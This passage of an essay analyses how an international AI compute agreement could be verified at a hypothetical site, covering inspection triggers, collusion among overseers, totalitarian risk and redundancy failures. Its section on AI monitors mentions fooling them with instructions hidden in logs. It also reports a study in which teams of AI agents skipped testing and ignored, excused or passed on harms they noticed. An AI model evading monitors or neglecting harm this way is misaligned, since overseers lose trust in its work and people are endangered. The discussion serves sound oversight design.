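Combining two moderately sensitive signals works better here than making one signal very strict. This assumes that the run raises both signals equally and that innocent fluctuations in one are unrelated to those in the other. But a busy holiday week could raise both at once and set off alarms at dozens of sites.

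An automatic trigger also creates new ways to cheat. A state could tamper with a rival's power meter to trigger an inspection, or cause harmless anomalies at its own sites until everyone ignored the alarms. Whoever sets the thresholds could quietly exempt an ally. The parties would therefore need to treat a change of threshold as a change to the rules that requires both blocs' consent.

### A default for each of the six powers

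At Greywater, the agreement could keep information coming in during a dispute while withholding most of what might cause harm if it leaked.

| Power | Default during a dispute | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The sensors keep recording, and both states see the site's total power use and network traffic | Both states together |
| Store | The archives keep every file for ten years | Both states together |
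| Read | The detailed files stay sealed | Three of the five institutes |
| Order an inspection | It goes ahead 48 hours after either state requests it | Five of the seven panel members, if they find the request abusive |
| Publish a finding | Every member learns whether the inspectors got in, but any accusation waits | Four of the seven panel members |
| Change the rules | The current limits stay | Both states together |

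Suppose Greywater's host starts the forbidden 23-day run and then stalls. On day 5, the power and traffic readings both look wrong for the declared work. The host has two days to explain and says nothing. On day 7, the rival state requests an inspection, and the host persuades only two panel members to call the request abusive. The inspection therefore stands on day 9, and the host has one more day to admit the team. The inspectors already have visas because both states approved a list of them in advance.

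The host can still refuse entry on day 10. If the chips needed a new license every week, the agreement could include a rule that automatically stops renewals while the host refuses entry. The license would then lapse on day 14. By that point the run would have used about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and it would break the limit at 10²⁶. An alarm after day 16 would come too late to stop the run this way.

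Nobody has built chips with such licenses. Without them, the refusal would still be an open breach, and other governments would have 13 days to respond before the run reached the limit.

Now suppose the rival is dishonest and requests inspections to disrupt Greywater's business. With 20 requests a year and three days per visit, it could disrupt the site for 60 days. A limit of four visits to any one site would reduce this to 12. After each visit, the panel could decide by majority, with neither state voting, whether the request had been abusive and, if so, take away two of the accuser's future requests. Both treaties have similar safeguards. The chemical weapons council can consider charging an abusive accuser for the inspection, and the test-ban council could suspend the accuser's right to request more.

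The rival might also tamper with the meters to create a false alarm. Greywater would then have to admit inspectors, but it would keep its license if it did. The main advantage over rules that lock every chip when talks fail is that an innocent party can end the penalty by its own action. A host with unrelated military secrets on the site would have a harder choice. Article IX lets such a host shield sensitive areas and offer other evidence of compliance, and an AI agreement could do the same.

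The default for changing the rules is the easiest to exploit. A state that likes the current limit can refuse every proposal to tighten it while technical progress makes the limit looser in practice. If better methods tripled what developers could do with the same amount of computing each year (an invented rate), then after two years a run of 10²⁶ operations could achieve what took 9 × 10²⁶ at the start. The agreement could instead cut the limit to a third every year unless both states chose to keep it, but then a state that wanted stricter limits could refuse every compromise. Aarne and Petrie describe another option, in which the rules start out very strict and can only become looser. This would suit governments that already fear the technology, but if they discovered a new danger after loosening the rules, they could not tighten them again.

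## Could the overseers collude, or all fail at once?

The overseers could collude. In collusion, unlike capture by one party, the parties who are supposed to restrain each other agree to misuse the system, so none of them will veto the abuse. At Greywater, for example, changing the rules takes both states' consent, which protects each state from the other but doesn't protect anyone from the two acting together.

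Suppose an audit room like Cankaya's screens a sample of Greywater's customer requests for banned work. The two governments agree to add political organizing to the list of banned subjects, and each receives the names of its own citizens whose requests are flagged. This follows the rules because both governments consented. An institute that holds a key but depends on one of them for money would find it hard to refuse. The customers have no key or panel seat they could use to block the change. Overseers have colluded before when they stood to gain, as Swiss intelligence did when it learned who owned Crypto AG.

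Rivals can also agree at the expense of other states, so hostility between two powers does not guarantee that either will defend a third country's interests. In August 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The finished treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required inspections only in countries that had none. It probably slowed the spread of the bomb, so many of the inspected countries gained from it too.

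Scher and colleagues rely on similar joint pressure. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring other AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work, using sanctions if persuasion fails. They admit this creates some paths to authoritarian rule, although they think the current race creates more.

Adding overseers makes a secret bargain harder to keep. If each member of a council had a 10% chance of exposing it in any year (an invented figure), a council of two would have a 35% chance of keeping the secret for five years, and a council of seven would have a 2.5% chance. But exposure helps only if somebody outside the council can act on it, and there is nothing to expose if governments change the rules openly.

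### Lasting totalitarian rule

The worst result of collusion would be a system of control that nobody could later remove. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why people might build one anyway. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, or beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people, and the threat of punishment would not stop them all.

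Preventing this would take constant surveillance of everyone, and a global institution strong enough to make every state carry it out. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom does not claim that the urn contains a black ball, or that the world should build such a system. He warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Even a surveillance system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". As a safeguard, he suggests dividing control so that the system could operate only with permission from several independent parties, and each official would see only the information that the task required. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

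AI monitoring can be much narrower than Bostrom's tag as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips. But suppose better methods each year tripled what developers could do with the same computing power, the invented rate from the previous section. After eight years, two chips could do the work that now takes 10,000. Monitors would then have to watch offices and homes, which is much closer to the tag. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that would make the agreement harder to verify.

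In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers a different danger, a single worldwide regime that never loses power. He argues that the Soviet Union and Maoist China were most secure when they were starving millions of people. They changed course after power passed to leaders who were no longer willing to cause such suffering to stay secure, largely because officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent that comparison by cutting itself off from the world, but it would fall behind its rivals. A worldwide regime might last because it would have no rivals and its officials would see no freer countries.

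Caplan puts the chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within 1,000 years, and lasting at least another 1,000, at 5%. The figure drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. He calls these numbers guesses, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost sleep over them. By his estimates, nearly all the risk comes from political unification, and he fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could be used to justify it.

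He worries less about cameras. They help a regime find dissidents, but he thinks the real threat to totalitarian rule is doubters inside the ruling party, whom a regime could find only by reading minds. An AI agreement could create demand for such a technology, because a reliable lie detector would make interviews with AI researchers far more useful. A ruling party could also use it on its own members.

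Dividing control answers Bostrom's fear of a single point of failure fairly well. It also does something for Caplan's, because states that inspect each other remain separate states. An agreement might even make a world government less likely, if it stopped one country from using a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest. (Bostrom has raised this possibility, but Caplan doubts that any country could keep such a lead for long enough.)

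But Caplan also thinks that a world of a few totalitarian states, like the three in George Orwell's *1984*, could be stable. Those states could hold separate keys and inspect each other faithfully, and their citizens would still have no free country to look to. Avoiding this depends on what kinds of government hold the keys and whether freer countries survive outside their control, not on any threshold or voting rule.

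### Who can contest a finding?

A more immediate worry for smaller countries is that they will be inspected without being able to challenge the findings. Researchers at a 2026 AI safety hackathon looked for this pattern in 128 arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. They coded each agreement for access (the power to inspect), recourse (the power to challenge a finding) and burden (the work of reporting and complying). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Two-party agreements had stronger inspections and heavier duties, while treaties with more parties offered more consultation but weaker powers to inspect.

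The coding records whether an agreement contains a mechanism, but not whom it affects. By this measure the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks almost mild, although only some members are subject to its inspections. The figures also don't measure whether weak recourse led to abuse. Two states of equal strength, for example, may not need an appeals procedure because each can retaliate.

Unequal rules can survive for decades if most of the countries they disadvantage still prefer them to no rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and nearly every country belongs to it. One member of the team argues that unequal agreements don't last, and points out that India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and built its own bomb, but that seems too strong.

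An AI agreement could give some of the seats or keys to smaller states and independent bodies, such as human rights organizations. One key would achieve little, because under Greywater's 3-of-5 rule it takes three refusals to keep a file closed. Bodies that neither government controls would need three of the five keys to stop the two governments, and they could then also block a justified request. Scher and colleagues want few required consents for this reason. Their objection is serious because a forbidden run could be finished in 23 days.

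It is much weaker against a right to contest. An accused state could appeal a finding after it took effect, so the appeal would not cause delay. Smaller states could also have a vote only on rules that treat them differently from the great powers, which would not affect emergency limits. But rules could be drafted to avoid that vote. For example, a ban on new data centers with more than 10,000 chips would apply equally to everyone but preserve the lead of countries that already had them.

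### When more guards mean less security

Adding overseers can also backfire even when all of them are honest. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

One is common-cause failure. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines, in extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A spare engine can keep a plane in the air, but it can also explode and destroy the others. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are of this kind. If each engine also had a 1% chance of failing on a flight (an invented and very pessimistic figure), a plane would crash on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two, 1.2% with three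 and 1.6% with four. Similarly, each monitor with a cable into Greywater adds a route that an attacker might use to disable the rest.

Sagan's second reason is that people relax when they know others are watching. In his model, one guard is 75% effective, and each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. The table compares Sagan's assumption with Bunn's alternatives, in which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed percentage. The force succeeds if at least one guard does.

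| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | More than 99% |

Nobody had published data on which column is closest to reality. Bunn finds the first column implausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces. He adds that a larger force can keep two people at every critical post, so a lone traitor can do less harm.

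The third reason is that people take more risks when they feel protected. The night before the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers worried that the cold would stop a rubber seal in its booster rocket from working. Four managers who had favored a delay changed their minds after an official reminded them of the backup seal, but the cold stiffened both seals. In the earlier example, three independent monitors cut the share of missed violations from 30% to 2.7%. But if governments then felt safe enough to permit ten times as many risky training runs, and violations rose in proportion, the number missed would hardly fall.

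Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons. Common-cause failure made extra guards counterproductive, and the problem grew worse when guards relaxed. Risk-taking did not make extra guards counterproductive. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that the designers of an AI agreement should worry most about what its monitors have in common.

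Overseers could all fail at once if they depend on the same supplier or source. Five institutes, for example, might buy sensors from one company or rely on tips from one intelligence agency. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States presented his story to the UN Security Council. The story seemed to be confirmed because several governments repeated it, but he later admitted that he had made it up.

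### A team of AI agents that stopped checking

Monitors will probably use AI to read the enormous logs that data centers produce. If all five institutes used the same model, Greywater's owner would need only one way to fool it, perhaps instructions hidden in the logs, to deceive them all. The company that built the model could also have trained it to overlook certain signs. Using models from different companies would be safer, but those models may share much of their training data, and most run on chips made by TSMC.

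Using several AI agents creates a further problem, even when they are all trying to help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 a patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both.

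Teams of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote programs that caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not have larger gaps on every task, though. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

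Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't either. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

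These results apply best to federated verification, where each institute checks its own part and may assume that somebody else is looking at the whole. They apply less well to the United States and China, because the agents shared a goal, while rival inspectors have a strong incentive to look for what the other side has missed. The agents were also building something rather than auditing it, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

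Their remedy, a safety lead who can change anything, is awkward for divided control because that person is an obvious target for capture. A monitoring body could instead have each bloc appoint a lead who must test the whole system and may raise an alarm, but who holds no key and has no vote.

### Limiting what colluders could do

The most dependable protection against collusion is to collect less data, since governments cannot misuse data that nobody recorded. For example, a power meter cannot reveal what a customer asked a model. The governments could later agree to install more intrusive sensors, but that would take time and visible work. However, monitors would miss some violations that fuller records would reveal.

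Deleting data on a set date limits how far back an abuse can reach. But it conflicts with the ten-year storage suggested for Greywater, which would let investigators return to old cases. One compromise would be to keep power totals and hashes for ten years but delete customers' requests after one year.

Deletion is hard to verify, and spare copies make it harder. If each of three archives independently had a 10% chance of secretly keeping a file, at least one copy would survive 27% of the time. The institutes could instead destroy their shares of the key that decrypts the file. The file would then stay readable only if at least three of the five institutes secretly kept their shares. If each independently had a 10% chance of doing so, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Each year's files would need a separate key, so that the institutes could destroy one year's key without losing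 access to the other files.

Public reports could state how many files the institutes had opened and on what kinds of suspicion, and list every change to the rules. This would make secret collusion harder, though cheats might learn what the monitors look for unless the details were published only after a delay. Reports would do little to restrain governments that don't mind being seen to collude, and would work best in countries with independent courts and a free press.

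A right to leave addresses Caplan's fear most directly, but it also helps countries that want to cheat. A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Three months would be enough for three runs like Greywater's, so an AI agreement would need a longer notice period, with monitors staying until it ended. If the departing state's chips fell back on a baseline of permitted uses, it would at least still have working computers.

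Under Scher and colleagues' plan, a state that left could still face sanctions and efforts to stop its AI development. That is a reasonable tradeoff if superintelligence would otherwise kill everyone, and Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is better than certain doom. But he would want strong evidence of doom first, because he thinks people have often overestimated such dangers and chosen remedies that did more harm.

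To guard against common-cause failure, each monitor could choose its own sensors, software, AI model and suppliers. This costs more and produces more disagreements to investigate. It also doesn't guarantee that the monitors will fail independently, so somebody would have to test that. American nuclear plants test their guards with mock attacks, and Bunn recommends using these exercises to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. A joint team could similarly run harmless but undeclared training jobs at Greywater and record which monitors detected each one. If two monitors each missed 30% of the jobs for unrelated reasons, both would miss the same job about 9% of the time. If both missed the same job 25% of the time, they would almost certainly share a weakness, even if they had nothing obvious in common.
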